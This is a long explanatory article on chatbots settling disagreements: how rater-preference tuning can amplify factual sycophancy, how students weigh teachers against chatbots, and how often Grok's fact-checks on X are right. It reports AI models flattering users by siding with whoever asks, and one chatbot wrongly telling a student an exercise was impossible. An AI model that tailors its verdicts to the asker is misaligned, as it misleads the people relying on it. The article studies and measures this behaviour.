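A model has to use what people tell it. If you say that your train leaves at nine, it should plan around that. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that factual sycophancy is a failure of this ability, in which the model gives a user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves. A bare assertion deserves very little weight in a dispute. If Ana and Ben know equally little about latitudes, his "I think it's New York" and her "I think it's Rome" cancel out. But a model that gets only Ben's message doesn't have Ana's guess to offset his.

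Tuning on human ratings adds to the problem. Cheng and colleagues examined some of the paired answers that developers use for this tuning. In the pairs about personal advice, 38 percent of the answers raters preferred validated the user's feelings or point of view, compared with 33 percent of the rejected ones. Tuning can magnify this small difference.

If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a disagreeing one only 55 percent of the time, the usual formula for turning comparisons into scores gives the agreeing answer a score that is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers then adjust the model towards high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The best trade-off multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88 percent of the time. Real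 tuning is more complicated, but raters' slight preference for agreeing answers can make a model agree much more often.

The apps may add to the effect. Klem and Peters suggest that companies are giving their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, which would fit the higher rates in three of the four apps. Their experiment couldn't isolate the cause, and DeepSeek's app had a lower rate.

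### Asking the same question four ways

A user can't see any of this in a single reply. If Ben says that 18 − 12 is 6 and the chatbot agrees, it may have worked out the answer or copied him. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) calls working it out genuine agreement. Telling that apart from copying requires a case where the user is wrong, which people in a dispute can create by swapping sides.

Suppose Ben adds wine to a stew, simmers it for 15 minutes and says that the alcohol has all gone. Ana says that a lot is left. She is right, since tables from the US Department of Agriculture put the remainder at about 40 percent. They could ask in four ways:

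- Neutral: "How much of the alcohol is left after wine simmers in a stew for 15 minutes?"
- Leading: "The alcohol in wine is all gone after 15 minutes of simmering, isn't it?"
- Ben's side as "me": "I say the alcohol is all gone after 15 minutes of simmering. My friend says a lot is left. Who is right?"
- Sides swapped: "I say a lot of the alcohol is left after 15 minutes of simmering. My friend says it is all gone. Who is right?"

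Each version needs a new conversation with the app's memory off, because otherwise the model would use earlier versions when answering later ones.

If the chatbot agrees with "me" in both of the last two versions, it is following the asker, and neither verdict is evidence about the stew. Nor are the verdicts evidence if it agrees with "my friend" both times, which can happen when a model overcorrects. If only the leading version gets a different answer, the model has probably accepted the assumption in the question, and Ana and Ben should ignore that answer. A single change can also happen by chance. Klem and Peters ran each pair of stories three times in the apps, and the results differed between runs in 9 percent of cases. Asking each version twice helps separate chance from the effect of the wording.

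A verdict that is the same in all four versions is only somewhat more trustworthy. In the geography example, the model gives Ana and Ben the same answer about 76 percent of the time, and that answer is right in 89 percent of those cases, compared with 80 percent for a single neutral question. Rewording the question will not reveal the remaining errors. Many cooks believe that the alcohol burns off, and a model that learned this from their recipes could repeat it in every version, so Ana and Ben would need to look at the tables.

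People sometimes try to avoid flattery by describing their own quarrel as someone else's. Cheng and colleagues tested this by rewriting prompts in the third person. On posts where Reddit had blamed the writer, GPT-4o had validated writers 76 points more often than people did, and the rewriting cut this gap to 32 points. But the verdicts hardly changed. GPT-4o cleared both sides in 35 percent of the swapped pairs, down from 40, and a large Llama model's rate went from 67 to 68 percent. So writing in the third person seems to reduce flattery more than bias. It also affects answers about facts, as the effect of quoting an expert shows.

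### Asking together

If both people put their case in the same conversation, the model gets both accounts, but the evidence that this produces better verdicts is indirect. *DRAssist* (2025) gave three models the arguments of both parties in disputes about car insurance and internet domain names. The models were better at picking the stronger party when they had to assess each argument before deciding. Even with both sides' arguments, however, all three leaned towards the party that had brought the complaint in the domain-name cases.

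In a group chat, a model may also choose between people without making that clear. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models pairs of conflicting instructions with equal standing. The models often followed one instruction more than the other without mentioning the conflict, although they acknowledged it when asked directly. This is only an analogy, since conflicting instructions are different from conflicting accounts of an argument, but it gives a couple a reason to ask the chatbot where their accounts differ before asking who is right.

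For a question of fact, it is simpler to agree on a neutral question before anyone types. Ana and Ben could settle on the first version of the stew question in a few seconds. Agreeing is much harder in a quarrel about conduct, where the wording is often part of the disagreement. When ChatGPT summed up the reporter's relationship, her boyfriend wanted to know why she got credit for "clear communication".

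## Students, teachers and the chatbot's answer

Ana and Ben disagree about Rome as equals, but in a classroom the teacher already has recognised authority. Suppose a physics teacher tells his class that old church windows are thicker at the bottom because glass slowly flows downwards. A student, Leila, secretly asks a chatbot, which answers that glass doesn't flow noticeably at room temperature and that the panes were uneven from the start. The chatbot is right, and the teacher has repeated a common myth.

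The teacher has two kinds of authority over Leila. She has good reason to trust him on school physics, even though he is wrong about windows. He also runs the class and marks her exam, whatever a chatbot says. If Leila keeps quiet, she may have to write down the myth to get the mark. If she speaks up, she risks annoying him, and she would look foolish if the chatbot were wrong.

### Whom students say they trust

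In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 school students aged 12 to 18 and 15 teachers in Germany about AI in the classroom. The students had no known connection with the teachers. Each person took part alone, usually for 45 to 60 minutes. The researchers showed them eight storyboards (short comic strips) about situations such as software sorting a class into groups. Each story had a good ending and a bad one. The researchers then compared what students and teachers had said on the same topic, looking for agreement and conflict.

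Students said they would trust a human teacher over AI because a teacher has a better connection with them and understands what they need. Many teachers feared students would trust AI over them. One with 15 years' experience thought students would suspect a teacher of forming groups just to separate the troublemakers, and might trust a computer's decision more. Nagashima and colleagues warn that teachers who wrongly expect students to prefer AI may offer less of the help that students want.

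These interviews have little bearing on Leila's problem, because the AI in the storyboards was tutoring software that chooses tasks and forms groups, and nobody asked the participants about a chatbot's factual answers. Software with no information about students' friendships is a poor choice for forming groups, but that is no reason to believe the teacher over a chatbot about glass. Most students and teachers in Germany had never used such software in class, so the participants were largely guessing how they would react.

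Students may also turn most often to a source they trust less. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight graduate students in computer science. Each student compared pairs of explanations about electrical engineering, one from a human and one from AI, some of which were wrong. The students first saw the pairs without source labels, then with correct labels and with swapped ones. They said they trusted instructors and teaching assistants more but turned to AI more often, because asking a person risked embarrassment. One admitted using AI "way more than I probably should" because nobody could judge a private question.

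Eight volunteers from one subject can't show how common this is, and the researchers had only the students' own accounts of whom they ask. But the same fear appears in the German interviews, where a 12-year-old worried that classmates would think anyone who asked for help was stupid. If the pattern is widespread, the German students and teachers could both be partly right, because students might trust their teachers more and still take most of their questions to a chatbot.

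### The argument about teachers' authority

Jose, Cleetus and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic authority and generative AI in learning spaces*, argue that chatbots erode teachers' authority. Chatbots answer immediately, fluently and confidently, so students come to see them as better informed than the teacher. Students may also assume that the chatbot is objective and the teacher biased. Teachers then have to defend their answers against the chatbot's, and some fall back on teaching that software can easily score. Women and teachers from ethnic minorities stand to lose the most authority, because students already challenge them more. Teachers who use AI for marking weaken their authority further, because they are then deferring to the same tool as their students.

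This is an opinion article with no data of its own. For its central claim, that students increasingly use ChatGPT to support or contradict their teachers, it cites a 1980 volume of interviews with the philosopher Michel Foucault, which can't be evidence about ChatGPT. It cites a more relevant source for its claim that students are more willing to ask ChatGPT for feedback than to ask teachers or classmates, even though they doubt its reliability. That fits what Pal's eight students said, but asking a chatbot for feedback is very different from using it to overrule a teacher.

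The reply is that a second source lets students challenge a teacher who is mistaken, as Leila's is. How much weight a challenge deserves depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the teacher is right 95 percent of the time, the chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

- teacher right, chatbot wrong: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095
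- teacher wrong, chatbot right: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

So they disagree on 14 percent of questions, and the teacher is right in 0.095/0.14, or 68 percent, of those cases. Leila should still side with her teacher, but the chance that he is wrong has risen from 5 to 32 percent, which is a good reason to check a textbook. If the chatbot were more reliable than the teacher, she should side with the chatbot. The calculation also assumes that she asks a neutral question. If she tells the chatbot she thinks her teacher is wrong, sycophancy makes its agreement weaker evidence.

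The reply is convincing as long as a disagreement leads someone to check, which teachers are well placed to do. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) points out that teaching staff make mistakes too, but can recheck what they said or consult the course instructor. Current chatbots can also search for sources, but a teacher is accountable for a mistake and can correct it in front of the whole class the next day.

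There are no good figures on how often students challenge a teacher with a chatbot's answer, or how often they turn out to be right. The fear that students rank chatbots above teachers rests mainly on opinion articles and teachers' predictions. Experiments have tested the narrower question of whether students can tell when a chatbot is wrong.

### What wrong answers do to learners

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested this with an introductory statistics chatbot that they had programmed to make specific factual errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and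 the researchers offered a small bonus for using it. A comparison group saw no errors.

On average, learners had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent in the comparison group. Undetected errors also left learners less confident in their ability. Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the low scores suggest that many were misled. Li and colleagues call the setting quasi-experimental, which usually means researchers did not assign people to groups entirely at random. If so, other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

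Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often, while people with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers reported fewer. The errors lowered scores most among women and among people who knew little about statistics. Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This method works poorly for beginners because they have few existing beliefs about the subject. In Bo (2025), *Invisible Saboteurs*, 71 percent of novices did not notice that a sycophantic chatbot was endorsing their misconceptions.

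*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more were less accurate when its answer was wrong but more accurate when it was right, so distrust isn't always an advantage. A disagreement gives people a better reason to check than general distrust does. Leila knows that her teacher and the chatbot can't both be right. Li's learners had no such warning, and neither does a student who asks the same question alone at home.

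Students do much better when asked directly to judge an answer. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave 38 engineering students four physics problems with solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong. The students accepted a wrong solution in only 6 of 76 judgments (7.9 percent) but rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1 percent). They knew more than Li's learners, since all had taken or were taking a relevant course, and had more errors to find, since half the solutions were wrong. Students who used AI more often judged less accurately, though this is a correlation in a small sample.

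Rejecting right answers becomes a serious problem when most answers are right. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 percent of the time and students reject its answers at the rates in this study. They would reject

0.95 × 0.211 + 0.05 × 0.921 ≈ 0.25

of all answers, and about 81 percent of the rejected answers would be correct. Real students would probably relax if errors were this rare, and would then miss more of them.

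Errors can be rarer still. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, and flagged factual errors in five. At that rate, a student who received 100 messages would have about a 13 percent chance of seeing at least one error. But in an earlier maths experiment described by The Hechinger Report, ChatGPT got only half the problems right. Li's experiment shows how much damage an error can do, but the total damage depends heavily on which chatbot students use and for what.

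A chatbot's wrong answer can also make a student distrust a teacher's exercise. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) used a programming task designed so that GPT-3.5 would tend to get it wrong. After several failed attempts, the chatbot told one student that the exercise was impossible, and the student quit. The student had reason to doubt this, because people who set exercises usually make sure the exercises can be solved. Newer models would rarely fail at a beginner's exercise.

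### When a group asks the chatbot

Students who disagree with each other can also let a chatbot choose between their answers. The evidence comes from interviews and course surveys, and none of it measures whether groups that do this get more answers right.

The closest case is *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (Zhang, Sun and An, 2025), which followed 22 students through three debates in a design history course in China. Each team of five used ChatGPT on one shared laptop. One student said its answers had resolved some disagreements within the group, while others said they criticised an answer before using it. The debates were about questions with no true answer, such as whether ornament is a crime. A team with ten minutes to prepare also has good reason to accept any workable answer.

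A chatbot can also prevent a discussion from starting. In *A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024), an instructor reports that most students in a compulsory class found group work less rewarding with ChatGPT. One wrote, "There was less discussion and more asking to ChatGPT." Students made more progress with the chatbot than with each other, so the instructor cut the groups from four people to two. But in an elective class, the most common view was that ChatGPT improved group work, partly because students spent less time fixing minor coding errors. These students may still have found things to discuss because they had chosen the subject.

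In *Generative AI as a lab partner*, Kilde-Westberg, Johansson and Enger (2024) watched 19 Swedish high-school students measure the speed of sound with help from GPT-3.5. Six of the seven groups called it a good substitute for the teacher on conceptual questions. The researchers had deliberately kept some instructions vague to encourage heavy use of the chatbot, and the students' satisfaction doesn't show that its answers were right. The paper cites another study, in which 102 undergraduates judged four ChatGPT answers, one correct and three wrong, to each of three physics problems. Their accuracy depended closely on how much physics they already knew. A group therefore has an advantage over a lone student mainly when one member knows enough to object and the others listen.

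### Lessons in checking a chatbot

American schools have begun to teach students about chatbots' errors, according to *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026), an Associated Press report from August. At a training session in Charleston, South Carolina, an instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world, and it labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth". She recommended the demonstration to teachers who want children to trust these tools less. The district's course for students uses familiar situations, such as a chatbot inventing studies for a research paper, and includes advice to verify every factual claim. Utah's AI education specialist led training for more than 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of the state's total. Thirty-seven states have published guidance on AI for schools.

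The map is memorable, but anyone can see it is wrong. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students reported catching invented references and plain factual mistakes. Flawed reasoning is harder to catch because recognizing it takes knowledge of the subject. A student who learns from the map that AI errors look absurd might even trust a sensible-looking answer more.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a more realistic exercise. Students designed their own chatbots, and the software rewrote some replies to be fluent but wrong, without telling the students. It did this when a student's instructions to the chatbot were unclear, too general or inconsistent, and stopped once the instructions improved. Students could have concluded from this that good instructions prevent errors, which is only partly true.

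Gecker and Bynum report no test of whether the lessons in Charleston or Utah work. The case for such teaching rests partly on older research about websites. In the opinion article *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) say studies show that students can get better at judging online information. Skill with websites may not carry over fully to chatbots, because a reader can look up who runs a website, but an unsourced chatbot answer has no author to look up. In a pilot study by the Digital Inquiry Group, a research team that includes Wineburg and Ziv, students praised an unsourced ChatGPT answer for its detail. An opinion piece about the study in Education Week (2025) quotes two of these students but doesn't say how many others agreed. Wineburg and Ziv's October 2026 opinion article, *Think Your Students Know More About AI Than You Do?*,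 lists four things that students don't understand about AI.

In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested changes to the chatbot instead of lessons for the student. Shorter replies helped learners catch errors of logic but didn't lead them to consult other sources more. A chatbot that always expressed doubt made learners less likely to adopt its wrong answers, with mixed effects on how much they learned. Constant doubt doesn't show which answers are wrong, so a learner can only discount them all. A lesson that taught only suspicion could have the same problem. Teachers could avoid this by having students mark a set of chatbot answers, as Deutsch and Oca did, but with most of the answers correct, so that a student who rejected everything would score poorly.

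## Calling Grok into public arguments on X

Leila consulted her chatbot in secret, but people on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, consult one in public. Since March 2025, they have been able to call Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, into a thread by tagging it. If Ben posts that New York is further north than Rome, Ana can reply "@grok is this true?" Grok's answer appears under her question, where Ben and anyone else can read it.

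Ana and Ben both accepted the phone's answer at dinner, but on X Ana alone chose to ask Grok, and Ben may dispute its answer, ignore it or never see it.

### Who asks, and how often

The fullest count comes from Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, who collected English-language requests for fact-checks on X between February and September 2025, including requests to Perplexity, a rival chatbot that users can also tag. Their total changed as they revised the paper. Early in 2026, *grok is this true*, an article in Indicator, a publication about digital deception, put it at almost 1.4 million. The February version of the paper counted 1,671,841 requests and put fact-checks at 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two chatbots. The latest version, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests, according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*.

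People kept making these requests after the novelty wore off. Wack and Warren drew a 10 percent random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and used a stock phrase such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 replies, which implies about 479,000 such requests in two months, or about 8,100 a day. The 2025 total averages about 6,400 a day, even though it covers two chatbots and a wider range of wordings.

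The February version of *@Grok Is This True?* reports that users who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse is true for Perplexity. The make-up of X can't explain this difference, because both groups are on the same network. People seem to choose a chatbot partly by their politics. That makes it harder for a chatbot to settle a political argument, since a Republican who tags Grok and a Democrat who tags Perplexity are consulting different arbiters.

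Users can prefer Grok without trusting it. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues studied 41,735 English-language exchanges from August to November 2025 and grouped the users by how they described themselves. Grok was an opponent in 16.9 percent of exchanges with users whose profiles expressed patriotism and conservatism, compared with 12.2 percent overall. Most people who tag Grok are active but not influential. Half had 184 followers or fewer, and three quarters had posted more than a thousand times.

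### What people want from Grok

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) give the most detailed breakdown of purposes. They collected 169,137 exchanges from the first twelve weeks after the launch and had a language model label each one. The last row of the table combines three small categories, and its figure is the remainder after subtracting the other rows.

| Purpose | Share of requests | Example |
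|---|---|---|
| Information | 36.6% | "Who is in this picture?" |
| Verification | 17.8% | "Is this true?" |
| Debate | 12.5% | "Who is right?" |
| Humour | 9.9% | "Based on my posts, roast me" |
| Understanding a post | 4.4% | "Explain this post" |
| Harassment | 0.4% | "Define woke for this idiot" |
| Casual chat, images and other | 18.4% | "Ghibli this photo" |

These shares are approximate. The model's balanced accuracy was about 77 percent when compared with labels that two research assistants gave to 500 of the exchanges. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to correctly identifying when a purpose is present and when it is absent. The debate category also mixes factual disputes with questions such as whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer.

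Mei and colleagues put fact-checking at 21.7 percent of requests, but they let one exchange count under several categories. Renault and colleagues put it at 7.6 percent. The difference comes mostly from what researchers count as fact-checking.

Mei and colleagues also assigned each exchange a single role for Grok. In 34.6 percent it was an "oracle" that people asked for information. In 19.4 percent it was an advocate, where users wanted support for a position and often used openings such as "isn't it the case that". It was an adversary in 12.2 percent and a "truth arbiter", deciding whether a disputed claim was true, in 11.2 percent. The last three roles add up to 42.8 percent, so arguments account for a large part of what Grok does on X, though people sought its support more often than its judgment.

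Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *@GROKSET* that users frequently call on Grok as an authoritative arbiter in polarising political debates. They base this on reading examples and on sorting 182,707 conversations by topic. The largest groups included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates a voter should choose for competence and credibility, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge".

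The roles that Mei and colleagues identified are better evidence of what people wanted from Grok than the topics, which show only what people were talking about. The Nigerian question also has no true answer in the way that a question about Rome's latitude does. Requests that use the stock phrases are mostly about facts. Wack and Warren found that, of those Grok answered, 89.8 percent concerned a stated claim, 5 percent asked whether an image or video was authentic, and 4.6 percent asked whether someone had said the quoted words.

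About 84 percent of the questioned posts that were still online had started a thread, and only 15.5 percent were replies to someone else. In the sample from Mei and colleagues, the post at the top of the thread had a median of 39,304 views, and its author typically had many more followers than the person tagging Grok. The usual request therefore comes from a reader who doubts a stranger's popular post, rather than from someone in the middle of an argument. People also tag Grok deep inside long threads, where Mei and colleagues found fact-checking and debate more common than at the top.

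### After the answer appears

Grok answers quickly, but not every time. Bobek and colleagues measured a median wait of 2.68 minutes in spring 2025, and Wack and Warren found 59 seconds in early 2026. Mei and colleagues found that only 62 percent of the posts that tagged Grok in autumn 2025 got a reply. At busy times, X now reserves replies for paying subscribers.

Most of Grok's answers give readers little to check. Wack and Warren sorted the answers by the evidence offered and found that 30.4 percent named a source or gave a link, 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 percent stated a verdict with no evidence.

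Someone who disagrees with Grok's answer can argue with it. Private chatbots often change their answers under this kind of pressure, but Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy in the threads they read. Grok frequently defended its answers with phrases such as "I stand by the facts", though the researchers didn't measure how often it changed them under pressure. One possible reason for the difference is that Grok replies in a thread that already contains someone else's view, so it has more to go on than what the person tagging it says.

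Holding firm helps only when Grok's answer is right. In March 2026 Grok told users that a video of burning oil in Tehran showed a 2017 fire in Los Angeles. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told Grok in the thread to revise its answer to match a Community Note, a correction written by users. Grok repeated its verdict and cited footage from the BBC and other news organisations. Ordinary users have little chance of getting Grok to accept a correction in a thread if a senior X executive can't.

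Migliarini and colleagues compared posts within the same conversation, leaving out the one that started it, and found that Grok's got 37.5 percent fewer replies and 8.3 percent fewer likes than people's. They interpret this as low status, with users willing to query Grok but not to treat it as a peer. However, an answer that settled the dispute would also get fewer replies. The small gap in likes slightly favours this second explanation, because if people were simply ignoring Grok, the gap in likes should be about as large as the gap in replies.

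Their collection also seems to lean heavily towards answers that many people saw. Its Grok posts averaged 38.8 likes, compared with 0.78 in Mei and colleagues' sample. The finding may not hold for Grok's typical answer, which few people see even when the thread is popular.

### Does Grok protect people from insults?

Correcting a stranger in public often provokes abuse, and tagging Grok might be a safer way to do it. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 100 replies that corrected false claims on five topics: elections, vaccines, climate change, immigrants and crime, and mass shootings that people said were staged. For each topic, he randomly picked ten corrections that users wrote themselves and ten that they made through Grok. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections had been insulted, compared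 with none of the 50 who used Grok.

The sample is small, but chance can't explain a gap this wide. If 6 percent of all corrections through Grok attracted insults, the probability of finding none in 50 would be 0.94^50, or about 5 percent. The true rate for corrections like these is therefore probably below 6 percent, far lower than 72 percent.

The bigger problem is that users chose their own method of correction. People who tag Grok may be calmer to begin with, or may pick milder opponents. The wording also differed. Caramancion counted a bare question to Grok, such as "is this true?", as a correction, while the human corrections disputed the claim directly. Someone who asked the same question without tagging anyone might also have avoided insults.

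The way he selected the corrections may have widened the gap further. He included only corrections with at least one reply, and Grok's own answer may have counted as one. If it did, some of the corrections made through Grok may have had no human reply, and so no chance of attracting an insult. He also counted only attacks on the user, so anger directed at Grok would have been left out. Mei and colleagues found criticism of Grok in 7.9 percent of exchanges.

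Caramancion says the study can't establish cause. The idea is still plausible, since a correction from software is less of a personal challenge than one from a rival. A proper test would take people who were about to correct a post and randomly assign half to tag Grok, with both groups using the same wording.

### Tagging Grok to mock someone

The same distance can protect someone making an attack. Paisana, Couraceiro and Vasconcelos (2026), in *‘Grok, is this true?’*, read 525 replies that tagged Grok under posts by Portuguese parties and their leaders before the election of May 2025. Some users worded their questions so that Grok would make the accusation for them, which the paper calls "argumentation by proxy". One asked who the most lying politician in Portugal was and told Grok to give only the name. If Grok supplies a name, the user can say they only asked a question.

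Of the replies, 12.8 percent sought knowledge, while 30.7 percent moralised about a politician or stereotyped a political group. The largest category was innuendo, at 47.2 percent, but it is a poor measure of bad faith because it includes every reply whose tone the researchers couldn't determine, such as one that asked which company owned a newspaper. Replies to politicians in an election campaign are also likely to be more hostile than most replies.

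Even asking Grok "is this true?" can insult a post's author, because before Grok has answered, it already signals to everyone in the thread that the claim looks doubtful. A user who is certain that a post is absurd can tag Grok just to make that point.

Estimates of how many requests are insincere range from about 5 to 24 percent, but the researchers measured different things. Renault and colleagues excluded roughly 5 percent of answers as humorous, a method that can miss mocking questions that received serious answers. Bobek and colleagues classed 9.9 percent of all requests as humour, including many jokes unrelated to checking a fact. Wack and Warren had a language model compare each question with the post it appeared under, and the model classed 24.4 percent as rhetorical or not really questions.

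The highest figure may be inflated because it covers all the requests Wack and Warren collected, including those about posts that had since disappeared, and it is hard to tell whether a question is mocking without seeing the post it refers to. In their main sample, which leaves out deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, the model rated 31,696 of 36,675 requests as sincere, leaving 13.6 percent that it did not. Even if a quarter of the 2025 requests were insincere, well over a million were genuine, though some people may have asked more than once.

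Tagging Grok to embarrass someone can also backfire, because its public answer may support that person instead. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok called the questioned post true in 51.4 percent of the cases where it gave a clear verdict.

### A public authority with a small audience

The number of requests makes Grok look like a public authority, but usually very few people besides the person who asked see a given answer. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues found a median of 20 views after 48 hours. This is partly because people in their sample tagged Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the thread began, when most readers had moved on.

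The median hides a small number of widely read answers, though. The mean in the same sample was 147 views, about seven times the median. Grok posted around 8,500 English replies an hour, so the total comes to roughly

8,500 × 24 × 147 ≈ 30 million

views a day. This includes jokes and requests for information as well as fact-checks, and one person can account for many views. Still, Grok's combined audience is large even though the typical answer has almost none.

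One-time use is weaker evidence against Grok's authority than it appears. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8 percent of users tagged Grok only once, and they describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". But they randomly sampled Grok's replies and did not have each user's full history. If the sample caught one reply in ten, a user who had asked five times would have a 41 percent chance of appearing at all and a 33 percent chance of appearing exactly once. About 80 percent of the five-time users in the sample would then look like one-time users. The data also end in May 2025, when many people were trying Grok for the first time.

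Some people clearly use Grok a lot. Mei and colleagues collected only about one in 400 of its English replies, yet 636 accounts appeared more than three times, and one appeared 123 times. Long exchanges within a single hour may explain some of these repeat appearances. In the sample from Bobek and colleagues, debate made up 18.6 percent of repeat users' requests, compared with 10.3 percent for people who appeared once.

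Grok acts as an arbiter when the people in a thread accept its verdict, but none of these studies observed whether they did. The indirect evidence is mixed. People bring Grok many contested claims, but they also choose between chatbots along party lines, and 13.5 percent of the exchanges in the sample from Mei and colleagues involved a user debating Grok. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks once they knew they came from Grok. This evidence suggests that many people consult Grok in public, mostly for their own benefit, and that it acts as an arbiter in some unknown fraction of cases.

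Requests for Grok's fact-checks can be informative even when nobody trusts its answers. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) advises against relying on Grok for breaking news, but he has built a public tracker of the posts that get the most fact-check requests. He argues that many people asking "@grok is this true?" is a good sign that a post contains viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. Since Grok called about half of the questioned posts true, the requests are better evidence that people doubt a post than that it is false.

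## How often the verdicts are right

Measuring how often a chatbot is right requires correct answers to compare with its verdicts. Researchers usually use professional fact-checkers' verdicts for this and report an agreement rate, the share of items on which the chatbot and the fact-checker give the same verdict. The agreement rate isn't the same as accuracy, because fact-checkers also disagree with one another.

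Fact-checkers can disagree even when they know the same facts. Suppose someone posts that Rome and New York are at the same latitude. One fact-checker calls this true because the cities are only about 1.2 degrees apart. Another calls it false because Rome is 130 kilometres further north, and a third calls it partly true. If Grok answers "true", it agrees with one of the three, though none of them is wrong about where the cities are.

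### Agreement with fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand have made this comparison for Grok in successive versions of *@Grok Is This True?*. The figures for the latest version come from Wack and Warren, who cite it.

| Version | Posts | Grok agreed with a fact-checker | Fact-checkers agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

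Grok matched the fact-checkers less often than they matched each other, but the gap shrank from 9.5 percentage points in the early version to 1.4 in the later one. This doesn't show that Grok improved. More than half of the change, 4.7 of the 8.1 points, came from the fact-checkers agreeing less with each other on the larger set of posts. Grok's rise of 3.4 points could easily be chance, since the margin of error on 100 posts is about 10 points either way. The later figure is also for one model, Grok-3, so the two versions may not describe the same system. The early version found Grok significantly worse than the fact-checkers, but the later figures don't clearly show that it is worse.

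An agreement rate of 58 percent sounds poor, but it is compatible with being right much more often than that. Suppose there are three possible verdicts (true, false and mixed), exactly one of them is correct for each post, and each fact-checker picks it with probability *a*. Suppose also that mistakes are independent and fall equally on the two wrong verdicts. Two fact-checkers then agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

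*a*² + (1 − *a*)²/2 = 0.593, which gives *a* ≈ 0.75.

If Grok is right with probability *g*, it agrees with a fact-checker when

0.75*g* + 0.125(1 − *g*) = 0.579, which gives *g* ≈ 0.73.

Under these assumptions, Grok is right 73 percent of the time and a fact-checker 75 percent. With the early figures, those rates would be 65 and 79 percent.

The assumptions could overstate Grok's accuracy. Mantzarlis reports that Grok relies on mainstream sources such as Wikipedia and Reuters, which fact-checkers also read, so a misleading source could lead both to the same wrong verdict. The assumptions could also understate Grok's accuracy, because in some disagreements, such as the one about latitude, neither side has made a factual mistake.

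Chatbot verdicts can also be compared with X's Community Notes. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that Grok and Perplexity judged 21 to 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading to be true. Some of these verdicts may be correct, because a true statement can mislead. Wack and Warren found that 37.4 percent of the notes displayed on posts Grok had judged true objected to framing, missing context or side details without disputing the main claim. If the same share applies to the posts in Glauser's report that the bots called true, the bots got the main claim wrong in roughly 13 to 18 percent of the posts found misleading.

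### Grok against Perplexity

Comparing two chatbots requires no fact-checkers, but it can only show that at least one of them is wrong. On posts that both had rated, Grok and Perplexity agreed 52.6 percent of the time and gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, 13.6 percent of the time. In the remaining third, at least one gave an intermediate verdict. At most one of two opposite verdicts can be right, so the chatbots' average error rate across all the posts both had rated was at least 6.8 percent. It could be far higher, because both can be wrong about the same post.

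A test from early 2026 found much closer agreement than the 2025 figures show, but most of the apparent improvement comes from how the verdicts were counted. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of posts that Grok had already rated. Among the posts it could resolve, the model agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones, or about 82 percent overall. This figure leaves out Grok's mixed verdicts, and leaving out the in-between verdicts from the 2025 figures as well gives agreement of at most 52.6/(52.6 + 13.6), or 79 percent.

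Renault and colleagues also found that the API versions of Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as fact-checkers agreed with one another. The bot on X may do worse because it has to reply within about a minute. Researchers can also query the API long after the event, when corrections are online, and this alone would raise the score. A good result through the API is therefore weak evidence that a user who asks in a thread on the day will get a correct answer.

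### The war of June 2025

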